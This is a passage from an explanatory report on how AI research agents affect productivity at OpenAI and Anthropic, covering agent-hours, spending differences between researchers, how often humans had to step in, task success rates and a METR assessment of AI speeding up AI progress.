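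Tunguz connects the 3.1 workdays with expectations that AI will make people three times as productive, and suggests that the gain may simply come from AI working 24 hours a day while people work eight. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that running agents for 3.1 times as many hours as people work doesn't show that research became 3.1 times as productive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that putting more agents on a problem leads to more loss and repetition, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain.

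The averages also hide large differences between researchers. Daily spending at the 90th percentile was above $7,000, more than ten times the median. Fortune (2026) concludes that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. If the heaviest users also ran far more experiments than similar colleagues, that would suggest many researchers hadn't yet learned how to use a team of agents. OpenAI's September report doesn't make that comparison.

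Most of the agents' work was still much lower-level than choosing a research direction. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output tokens, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The figures therefore describe human researchers with many assistants, and can't show what would happen if AI also chose the experiments.

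*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures, which OpenAI published in November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A company could cheaply add more agents to watch training runs, but it would probably need better ones for the inference code.

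Evidence from Anthropic may point to a larger effect. METR examined the company's internal data in November and found that Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress. However, Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.
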